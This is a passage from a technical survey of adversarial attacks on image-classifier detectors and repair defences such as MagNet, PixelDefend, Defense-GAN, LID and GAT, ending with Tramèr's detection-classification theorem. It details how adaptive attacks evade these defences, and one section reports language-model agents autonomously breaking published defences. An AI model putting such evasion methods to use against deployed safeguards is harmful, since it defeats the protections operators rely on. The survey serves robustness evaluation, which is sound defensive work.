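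Transferring an attack to a classifier defended with an extra class required changes with an average $L_2$ size of 5.3, compared with 2.26 for a direct attack. Transferring an attack between two undefended classifiers already required 5.1, so the extra class increased the size by only 4%. Against kernel density estimation, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

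An attacker who works from a local copy of a hidden detector benefits from passing the local threshold by a margin, which would be wasteful in a direct attack. The two detectors' scores will differ somewhat, so the hidden one may flag an input that only just passes the local threshold. In another MNIST test, low-confidence attacks transferred between two copies of a detector 84% of the time. High-confidence attacks transferred 98% of the time but required a 28% larger change.

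These attackers knew the classifier's or detector's design and had similar training data. This is realistic when a defence is built from published code and public datasets, but less so when it is trained on private data. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of security, because the attacker's local copy may have been poor.

### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A simple way to test an attack is to increase its budget until it should always succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace a picture of a cat with any unmodified photograph of a truck that the system accepts and labels "truck". If the attack still fails at this budget, its search method is faulty.

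Without a detector, a budget of 0.5 is enough for the check, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier can give grey only one label. With a detector, this argument no longer holds, because the system may reject the grey image.

An attack's success rate should also never fall as its budget grows, since a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. MagNet's CIFAR-10 results fail this check, because MagNet did better against the iterative attack at an $L_2$ budget of 0.50 than at 0.25. The figure for 0.50 therefore overstates MagNet's robustness by at least seven points.

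An attack can pass both checks and still be too weak at the budget that matters. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore propose the binarization test, which plants adversarial inputs and checks whether the attack finds them. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Sample many points well inside the budget around the image, and one or a few points at its edge.
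2. Pass all of them through the original classifier up to its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if no perfect separation is possible.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class classifier. The edge points are adversarial by construction, so the attack should find one of them or another input that gets the same label.

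The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Running a random search with a similar number of tries shows how hard the test is. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, a pass means little. The tester can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. In one, the attack found the planted input only 4% of the time because the evaluation code let part of the network change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and gave PGD more steps, the attack found the planted input 100% of the time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

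Two of the flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack itself worked, but the evaluation aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke their defences, so failing it doesn't prove that an attack is useless.

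#### Adapting the test to detectors

If the defense includes a detector, the detector must also accept the planted input. The regular test leaves the detector unchanged and redraws the edge points until it finds some that the detector accepts. But the detector may accept almost everything in this artificial task, and then an attack that ignores the detector would pass the test.

The inverted test deals with this by reversing the detector's decisions. It adds edge points that the detector flags, and the attack must find an input that is both mislabelled and flagged. An attack must pass both the regular and inverted tests. One published attack that ignored the detector scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An adaptive replacement, which also matched the internal features of a natural image, scored 0.99.

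The three detectors in these experiments use the classifier's confidence or its internal activations. A detector that models pixels could be harder to test, because the edge points are the original image plus random noise, which raises reconstruction and likelihood scores. At some budgets the detector may reject every edge point, and the tester would need another way to choose a point to plant. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be impossible to adapt to classifiers that choose labels by likelihood, such as those of Li and colleagues.

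### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they examined. An attacker had to study each defence and choose a suitable loss and method.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of that choice in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool searches through combinations of known attacks, loss functions and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or approximating its gradient. They compared it on 24 defences with AutoAttack, which applies the same four attacks to every defence. The tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial inputs on ten of the models and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. It can only combine parts that people have already put into its library, and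 Yao and colleagues considered inventing truly new attacks to be beyond the ability of automatic methods.

Language-model agents can write code for a particular defence, which makes them a stronger test of the 2020 claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many published image defences such agents can break. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on natural images. In the preprint, the best agent broke 21% of the research implementations. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best-known single model in the ensemble, broke 30% of the research implementations.

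The gap between research code and exercises suggests that messy software caused much of the difficulty. In the preprint, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have, so these failures aren't evidence that the defences are robust. On the other hand, some of the defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate. The overall rates also combine detectors with other kinds of defence.

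Work on language models provides similar evidence. *Claudini* describes AI agents that devised attack algorithms stronger than existing ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that automated adaptive attacks weakened most of the defences that had resisted static attacks, though some still gave protection. Neither result shows how well current agents would do against image detectors, but the 37% figure comes from models available by mid-2025, so it probably understates current agents' success.

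The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore too strong, since agents have broken more than a third of the research implementations without a person designing each attack. Attacks still have to be adapted to each defence, but the agents did this themselves. A successful automated attack shows that a defence is broken, while a failed one may only mean that the agent couldn't get the code to run.

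## Which detectors were defeated, and by how much

Published attacks have removed most of the protection that detectors seemed to offer, though some detectors lost much more than others. The table lists the main results for detectors and repair steps that use reconstruction, likelihood or a related score. The figures come from four papers: Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors; *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*; the re-examination of thirteen defences by Tramèr and colleagues; and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). The earlier MagNet results are Meng's.

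| Defence | Score | Earlier result | Attacker knew | Result of the attack | Average $L_2$ change, or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, MNIST | Likelihood of internal features | Caught a static Carlini-Wagner attack | Everything | Evaded | 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout, MNIST | Variation in randomised outputs | Caught 75% of the same attack | Everything | 98% success | 2.05 to 3.68 |
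| MagNet, MNIST | Reconstruction error | Handled over 99% of the same attack | Design, not parameters | 99% success | 1.64 to 2.25 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction error and classifier outputs | Handled 94% of the same attack | Design, not parameters | 100% success | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| PixelDefend's repair step, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | 46% accuracy | Everything | 9% accuracy | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ |
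| Defense-GAN's repair step, MNIST | Distance to a generated image | At most 30% success | Everything | 45% success | Up to about 4.0 |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | Distances between internal features | 0% success | Classifier only | 97% of altered images accepted | 0.015 in $L_\infty$ |
| Odds Are Odd, CIFAR-10 | Effect of noise on the logits | 71% detected | Everything | 0% detected | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ |
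| Generative classifier, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood and label probabilities | Some accuracy left at 25/255 | Everything | 100% success | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ |
| GAT, integrated, CIFAR-10 | One detector per class | 30% robust accuracy | Everything | 11% | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ |
| GAT, generative, CIFAR-10 | One detector per class | 55% robust accuracy | Everything | 37% | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ |

The success rates mean little without the last column, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image and should succeed nearly every time against any defence. A good defence forces the attack to make a larger change, whereas under a fixed limit it would keep the classifier's accuracy higher.

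A distance of 0.45 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about two levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. A distance of 3.81 on MNIST, also spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 14% of its range.

### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed them. None used an autoencoder or a generative model of whole images, but several are closely related to methods that do. Even against a static attack, six did much worse than their developers believed. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

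Much of the early optimism came from testing detectors against weak attacks. One detector, a small network that took the outputs of the classifier's internal layers as input, caught 99% of images from FGSM and from JSMA, an early attack that changes a few pixels at a time. Against a static Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. An adaptive attack evaded it completely, and the average change to the image rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, which is about one colour level per value.

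#### A signal that came from the border

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from those whose weights vary most across the training set to those whose weights vary least. Adversarial MNIST images had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Measuring these weights is nearly the same as computing a reconstruction score, because rebuilding an image from the first $k$ patterns gives a squared error equal to the sum of the squared weights left out.

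The difference between natural and adversarial MNIST images came from the blank border around the digits. Border pixels are almost always exactly 0 in natural images, and the attack made some of them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial ones.

Even on MNIST, the attacker can avoid the problem by changing only the first $k$ weights. The weights that the model leaves out then keep their values from the natural image, so the reconstruction error doesn't change. The same thing can happen with an autoencoder as with a linear model, because an autoencoder also reproduces changes in some directions accurately.

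A related defence gave the classifier only the first few patterns, so that an attacker could not use the rest. With 25 patterns, fooling the network took nearly three times as large a change as with all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and it was more accurate.

#### Density estimation

Kernel density estimation, proposed by Feinman and colleagues, is the closest of the ten to a likelihood score. It takes the output $h(x)$ of the classifier's last hidden layer and compares it with those of the training images $X_t$ that have the predicted label $t$:

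$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The detector flags $x$ if this value is too low. (The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign, without which distant images would count as more probable.)

On CIFAR-10, the density detector failed even against adversarial images that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial copy and found that the copy had the higher density 80% of the time. A threshold that flags low densities would therefore tend to flag the original before the copy.

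This is possible under the formula because altering the image also changes the set of training images that the detector compares it with. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$ and an unusual photograph of a cat has squared distances of 2, 3 and 4 from three training cats, which gives a density of 0.068. An altered copy that the classifier labels "dog" might have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from three training dogs. Its density would be 0.184, so by this measure the copy is more typical of dogs than the original was of cats.

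Density estimation did much better on MNIST. It caught the static attack, and an adaptive attack needed an average change of 3.81 instead of 2.05, enough for people to start noticing something wrong with the digits. Carlini and Wagner think the detector works there because it behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found that similar classifiers resist attacks on MNIST. If they are right, the detector's success is due more to MNIST than to density estimation.

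#### Comparing whole sets of images

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the test that the expected perturbation score later applied to gradients, was also among the ten. Grosse and colleagues had used it to test whether a set of images as a whole was natural or adversarial. Under a static Carlini-Wagner attack, it found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images or with the entire CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, even though judging a set should be easier than judging one image at a time, since small differences add up.

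Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that statistical tests would not work "without significant modification". The later batch detector USAD and the expected perturbation score make such modifications by comparing internal features or gradients. Their good static results are consistent with the 2017 finding, but show that it depended on what the test compared.

#### Dropout, the best of the ten

Feinman and colleagues also proposed the dropout detector, which switches off some of the classifier's units at random. It caught 95% of static Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack did poorly, but their second succeeded 98% of the time by attacking many copies of the network at once, each with random units switched off.

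However, the attack had to make much larger changes. The average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and grew about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten "not completely broken". They explained that an image that fools many random versions of a network must be almost as robust as one that transfers to a different network, and such images always need larger changes.

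A change five times as large is still not very large. An $L_2$ change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is about five levels per colour value, and Carlini and Wagner describe the altered images as entirely imperceptible. The change is also well below 1.74, the largest $L_2$ change that the usual budget of 8/255 permits.

### MagNet against an attacker who trains a copy

Meng claimed protection for MagNet only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence's parameters. Carlini and Wagner attacked it under that condition. They trained 32 autoencoders, all different from the 16 they gave the defender, and searched for altered images that got the target label after reconstruction by every one of the 32 and also passed their own detectors.

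The attackers set their local detectors to flag 1% of natural images, while the defender's flagged only 0.1%. Because the local detectors were stricter, altered images that passed them had a margin against the defender's. On the first 1,000 test images, with a random target label for each, the attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

Meng's experiment with eight autoencoders did not include this test. An image that fools 32 autoencoders also tends to fool ones the attacker has never seen, so keeping the choice of autoencoder secret provides very little protection.

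MagNet made attacks harder, increasing the average change to the input by 37% on MNIST and by 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders or the other settings, and they expected tuning to make these changes smaller. Their CIFAR-10 result is a little less direct than the MNIST one because Meng's published code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so they rebuilt it from the description in the MagNet paper.

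The same paper covers APE-GAN, which resembles MagNet's reformer but trains the repair network as part of a GAN. The attacker had full knowledge of the defense and classifier, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the repair network and the classifier together. The attack always succeeded, and the average change to the images rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, the repair network even helped the attacker by moving the altered images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8.

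#### An attack that ignored MagNet

A later result is worse for MagNet in one respect, because the attacker did not know MagNet was in use. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which is the Carlini-Wagner attack with an extra penalty on the $L_1$ size of the change. The penalty removes small changes to unimportant pixels and leaves fewer, sharper ones.

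The best version of EAD got about 90% of its MNIST images and 80% of its CIFAR-10 images past MagNet with a wrong label, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. There were signs of this weakness in Meng's own results, where the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also changes few pixels, was the most successful of its three versions on both datasets.

Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the strong results Meng reported. Their CIFAR-10 version let through 52% of the static Carlini-Wagner images, far more than Meng's, so EAD's success there may partly reflect a poor copy of the defence. The MNIST result is more convincing, since the same copy stopped 90% of the Carlini-Wagner images but only about 10% of the EAD images.

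Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, with these results for the best EAD attack on MNIST:

| Version of MagNet | EAD success | Accuracy on natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 99.1% |
| With two detectors that compare classifier outputs | 55.6% | 97.8% |
| With larger autoencoders | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| With both changes | 66.3% | 97.6% |

Comparing the classifier's outputs helped a lot but lowered natural accuracy by more than a percentage point. Larger autoencoders helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but made EAD slightly more successful, and on CIFAR-10 raised its best success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. One plausible reason is that a larger autoencoder copies sharp details better, including those the attacker added.

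It is unclear how much EAD changed the images. On MNIST, its most successful version had an average $L_2$ distance of 2.80, nearly twice the 1.48 of the Carlini-Wagner attack. But the paper gives an $L_1$ distance of 0.43 for the same images, which is impossible if both figures use the same scale, because the $L_1$ distance is never smaller than the $L_2$ distance.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

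PixelDefend and Defense-GAN each offer a detector and a separate repair step that replaces the input with a more natural version before classifying it. Readers often confuse the two components, and the best-known attacks on both systems targeted the repair step.

#### PixelDefend

PixelDefend's repair step goes through the image one colour value at a time and replaces each with the value to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, within 16 levels of the original. Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by unrolling the repair process into one very deep network and running BIM on it, but the gradients vanished during backpropagation and the resulting images were identical to the originals. The attack took about ten hours for 100 images.

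They took this as one of three signs that such attacks would be hard to find. They had also failed to raise an image's likelihood with gradient methods, and they argued that a separately trained classifier and generative model would rarely be fooled by the same change.

All three signs were about the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied BPDA to the repair step, which avoided the vanishing gradients and cut accuracy to 9%. Leaving out the repair step, which amounts to a static attack, did not work at all.

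Song and colleagues' headline figure was 70%, higher than the 46% in the table. It was PixelDefend's accuracy under their strongest attack, using a classifier they had trained on FGSM images. The later attackers combined PixelDefend with a classifier trained using Mądry and colleagues' stronger adversarial training, and found that it added nothing to the classifier's own accuracy of 47%.

The 9% is the accuracy of a system that labels every image. PixelDefend's detector instead flags images with a low p-value, and the attackers did not report how many of their images it would have flagged.

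The detector is still open to doubt. Song and colleagues observed that PixelCNN is sensitive in only one direction, so changes that make an image more probable are hard to detect. Their repair step easily finds such changes without gradients. After repair, the p-values of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images were barely distinguishable from those of natural images.

After repair, an ordinary classifier still mislabeled more than half of the BIM images at 8/255, even though repair had made them more probable. This is only indirect evidence against the detector, because repair can move a value 16 levels further than the attacker did, so the result may be well outside the attacker's budget. A proper test would have to raise an image's likelihood and keep its wrong label while staying within 8 levels of the original.

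#### Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues also attacked their own repair step by differentiating through the search for the closest generated image. At most 30% of these attacks succeeded, and fewer than 5% succeeded against its strongest version, even though the attacks could change the image by any amount. When the size of the change is unlimited, a success rate that low usually means that the attack got stuck.

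*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports two better attacks on MNIST. In one, the attacker searches for an image that the generator can produce exactly, that lies close to the original and that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss for the attack. This always succeeded, with an average change only 1.46 times as large as on the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such an image alone, because the closest generated image is the image itself.

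Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect because it starts from random points and stops early. It moves the image away from where the attacker put it, so the attack fails. The other attack therefore used BPDA on this search, as with PixelDefend. It succeeded 45% of the time, with changes of up to about 4.0 in $L_2$, leaving accuracy at 55%.

Defense-GAN is one of the few defences here that kept more than half its accuracy, but its protection came from errors in its own search. A defender who improved the search to reduce false alarms might therefore make the attack easier.

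The images made directly with the generator may be a bigger problem for the detector than for the repair step. If the search were perfect, their reconstruction score would be exactly 0, lower than that of any natural image the generator can't produce. With the real search, the score would be somewhat higher, but the attackers did not measure it.

### A detector that confidence alone defeated

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input's distances to its neighbours grow. Let $r_i$ be the distance from the input to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a batch of natural images, using the classifier's internal features. Then

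$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}.$$

An input has a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) when its nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. For example, four nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7, while distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images usually had a high LID, and they trained a detector on the LID values from every layer of the classifier.

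Ma and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner loss, but it never succeeded. The gradient accounts for how the distances to an image's current neighbours change as the image moves, but not for the new neighbours it may get.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked the classifier alone, without trying to fix that gradient, and aimed for high confidence in the wrong label. With a perturbation limit of 0.015, about half the usual one, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images and 98% of natural ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

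Ma and colleagues proposed LID as a way to study adversarial images and told the attackers that they did not intend it as a defence. The case is still instructive because their own adaptive attack failed, which looked like strong evidence that LID was robust, but a simpler attack that ignored the detector did far better.

### Detectors whose developers had tested them adaptively

By 2020, most developers were running adaptive attacks before publishing. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined were detectors or included one, and each failed for a reason the original tests had missed. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences. All but one team replied, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

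#### Two detectors based on noise

The detector in Roth and colleagues' *The Odds Are Odd* is based on the idea that adversarial images are more sensitive to noise than natural ones. It measures how far the predicted label's logit is above each other label's, repeats the measurement many times with random noise added to the image, and flags the image if the gap shrinks too much on average.

Suppose a natural image's lead falls from 10 to 9 under noise, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the classifier to extreme confidence, so the lead might fall from 40 to 15, a drop of 25. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a lead of 0.5 might become −6, a drop of 6.5. Both drops are suspiciously large, but for opposite reasons: the PGD image starts far from the decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner image starts very close to it. Neither attack was designed to keep the drop in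 the normal range.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural image from another class and changed the input until its logits matched that image's. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had included noise in their own adaptive attack but kept PGD's usual objective, so the classifier still assigned their images abnormally high confidence.

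A similar detector by Hu and colleagues flagged an image if noise changed the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label, which would mean that the image was suspiciously far from the decision boundary. Hu and colleagues tested it with an attack that summed four loss terms. Their code also left out PGD's sign operation, so the attack barely changed the image where the gradient was tiny.

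Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They made an adversarial image that the classifier mislabeled with very high confidence, then blended it with the original and searched for a mixture that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

#### Generative classifiers

Li and colleagues' generative classifiers had resisted PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks even with very large budgets. They kept some accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which should have been a warning, because changes that large can turn any digit plain grey.

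The classifier was vulnerable partly because it samples ten random codes for each class. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unmodified MNIST image, the classifier mislabeled it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore succeed just by resubmitting an image.

The classifier's score is the sum of four terms, only one of which differed much between classes. Attacking the whole sum had obscured this. Tramèr and colleagues attacked that term alone and used 100 random codes instead of ten. Accuracy dropped below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 respectively. The divergence detector, which the attack was not designed to evade, caught only 20% of the altered images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

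Fooling both the classifier and the detector was easiest on CIFAR-10, where the generative model works on an ordinary network's features instead of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues changed the image until its features matched those of a natural image from another class, and this attack succeeded every time.

The MNIST version models the pixels, so the shortcut isn't available. The attack still got past both the classifier and the detector about 90% of the time, and 100% of the time after Tramèr and colleagues made the sampling repeatable. They attacked only the divergence detector, which had performed best in the original tests. Neither paper reports an adaptive attack on the plain likelihood thresholds for MNIST.

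#### GAT

Tramèr and colleagues expected GAT to be robust because Yin and colleagues had tested its detectors separately and had also designed an attack on the complete system. The one flaw in that attack was its choice of loss function.

In the integrated system, only the detector for the classifier's predicted class has to accept the image. Yin and colleagues' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier predicted "truck" but the ship detector had the highest score, the attack used its budget to make the image look more like a ship, and the truck detector rejected it.

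Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, raising only that class's detector score. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The same approach reduced the generative system's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

That 37% is probably close to the true figure. An attack with more steps and ten random restarts lowered it by only one more point, and the detectors showed no sign of gradient masking. The 37% is a real improvement on an undefended network, but lower than the accuracy of a single classifier with standard adversarial training.

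Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because GAT trains the truck detector to reject altered pictures of everything else, but not to keep accepting altered pictures of trucks. An attacker can therefore lower the score of the correct class as well as raise the score of a wrong one. Training against both might help, though they did not try it.

#### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four further detectors with the selective and orthogonal updates described earlier. They pushed the AUC of all four below 0.5, so the detectors ranked the adversarial images as more natural than the natural ones. Against one detector, the attack success rate rose from the 2% its developers had reported to 100% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

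These detectors used other kinds of score, such as statistics of neighbouring pixels, so the results do not directly measure reconstruction or likelihood scores. They do show that the developers' own adaptive tests were still unreliable in 2021.

### What held up, and what remains untested

Capsule networks may be the most favourable case for reconstruction-based detection. Qin and colleagues attacked their own detector with a method that sought both a wrong label and a low reconstruction error. It produced undetected adversarial images, but much less often than ordinary attacks fooled the classifier. Some of the successful images also looked like the target class. If a person would read an altered 4 as a 9, then arguably the label "9" is correct and the detector has not failed. But this was the developers' own test, and the history of GAT is a good reason to wait for an independent attack.

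Most of the other surviving claims depend on MNIST, where attackers had to make visible or nearly visible changes to evade density estimation and dropout. These results on handwritten digits give little assurance that the detectors would work on photographs.

Many of the attacks above work by matching the logits or features of a natural image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues point to evidence that such matching is hard when the classifier is adversarially trained, and they expect that their attack on the noise detector would probably fail in that case. They leave open how well a detector combined with a robust classifier would detect attacks, and whether a better attack exists.

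Several newer detectors, including DiffDefense's reconstruction score, Wang and colleagues' GAN-based detector and the expected perturbation score, have results only against static attacks. USAD and the detector from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues have withstood adaptive attacks, but only ones that their own developers designed.

Independent groups do not appear to have tested any of these detectors with adaptive attacks as thoroughly as they tested MagNet or GAT. The detectors may still be good, but their results against static attacks are weak evidence of that, since MagNet's were excellent too.

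## Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Researchers have defeated detectors one at a time, with an attack adapted to each, so a better detector might still survive. Tramèr proved a theorem that makes this less likely. Any system that withstands every alteration within a budget $\epsilon$ by detecting the bad ones can be converted into a classifier that withstands every alteration within $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting any input. Robust classification remains unsolved after years of work, so a claim to have solved detection is much stronger than it seems.

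Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The second is that a system with a detector has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. In 2022, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted the first claim immediately. They had no similar benchmark for the second. According to the theorem, the second claim implies the first, except that the implied classifier may need more computing time.

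### Turning a detector into a classifier

As before, let $f$ be the complete system, detector included. The theorem constructs a classifier $g$ that always gives a label. Its error rate on natural inputs is no higher than that of $f$ (counting rejections as errors), and

$$R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(g) \le R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f).$$

The left side is the share of test images that $g$ mislabels under some alteration within $\epsilon/2$. The right side is the robust risk with detection of $f$ at the full budget. Given an input $\hat x$, the classifier $g$ works as follows:

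1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ gives a label, output it.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and output the label that $f$ gives it.
3. If $f$ rejects all of them, output a random label.

To prove the inequality, suppose that $g$ mislabels $\hat x$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of a natural image $x$. This can happen in three ways:

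- $f$ accepted $\hat x$ and mislabelled it. Then $\hat x$ is an undetected adversarial input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- $f$ rejected $\hat x$, and the search found an input $x'$ that $f$ accepts but mislabels. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$. So $x'$ is an undetected adversarial input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
- $f$ rejected everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. That includes $x$, so $f$ rejects the unaltered image.

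Each of these counts as a failure of $f$ on $x$. So $g$ fails only on images where $f$ also fails, which proves the inequality. On natural inputs, $g$ repeats every label that $f$ gives, so $g$ is at least as accurate as $f$.

A number line shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the only natural cat is at 0 and the only natural dog is at 10. The system labels inputs from −1 to 1 "cat" and inputs from 9 to 11 "dog", and rejects everything else. The system is robust with detection at a budget of 8, because an attacker who moves the cat by up to 8 gets either "cat" or a rejection, and one who moves the dog by up to 8 gets either "dog" or a rejection.

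The classifier built from this system searches up to 4 on either side of a rejected input. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where the accepted inputs are all labelled "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 8, the search covers 4 to 12, where they are all labelled "dog". The system can reject an input at 8 just because nothing natural is there, but the correct label depends on which natural input was moved, and the classifier is guaranteed to recover that label over only half the distance.

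Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. One simple code sends each bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver can detect the error because the bits no longer match. But choosing the nearer codeword corrects only a single flip, because two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111. Tramèr's construction is a version of this decoding, with natural images as the codewords and the perturbation as the noise.

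The theorem also carries some known limits on classifiers over to detectors. For certain tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs must have at least a certain robust risk at a budget $\epsilon$. It follows that any equally accurate system with a detector has at least that risk at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's paper prints $\epsilon/2$ here, which would be a stronger statement than the theorem supports.)

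### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier $g$ that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The new system checks every point within $\epsilon/2$ of its input. If $g$ labels any of those points differently from the input, the system rejects the input. Otherwise it outputs $g$'s label. The system's robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$ is at least $g$'s robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$.

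To see why, suppose the system accepts an altered image $\hat x$ with a wrong label, and $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of the natural image $x$. Since the system accepted $\hat x$, $g$ gives the same wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so $g$ mislabels it and is not robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

Tramèr states this converse for any distance measure, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point always exists for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ if pixels can take any value, but it may not exist for $L_0$. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both.

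The converse has a drawback that the first construction doesn't. The new system rejects a natural image whenever the label changes somewhere within $\epsilon/2$, so its accuracy on natural images falls to the robust accuracy of $g$. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of natural images correctly, and 75.3% under attack at 8/255. The construction would turn it into a system with about 75% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but it would reject at least 18% of natural images.

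Consistent prediction-based rejection, Chen and colleagues' defence that rejects inputs near the decision boundary, approximates this construction with less compute. It uses PGD instead of an exhaustive search and covers a much smaller radius.

### Checking published claims

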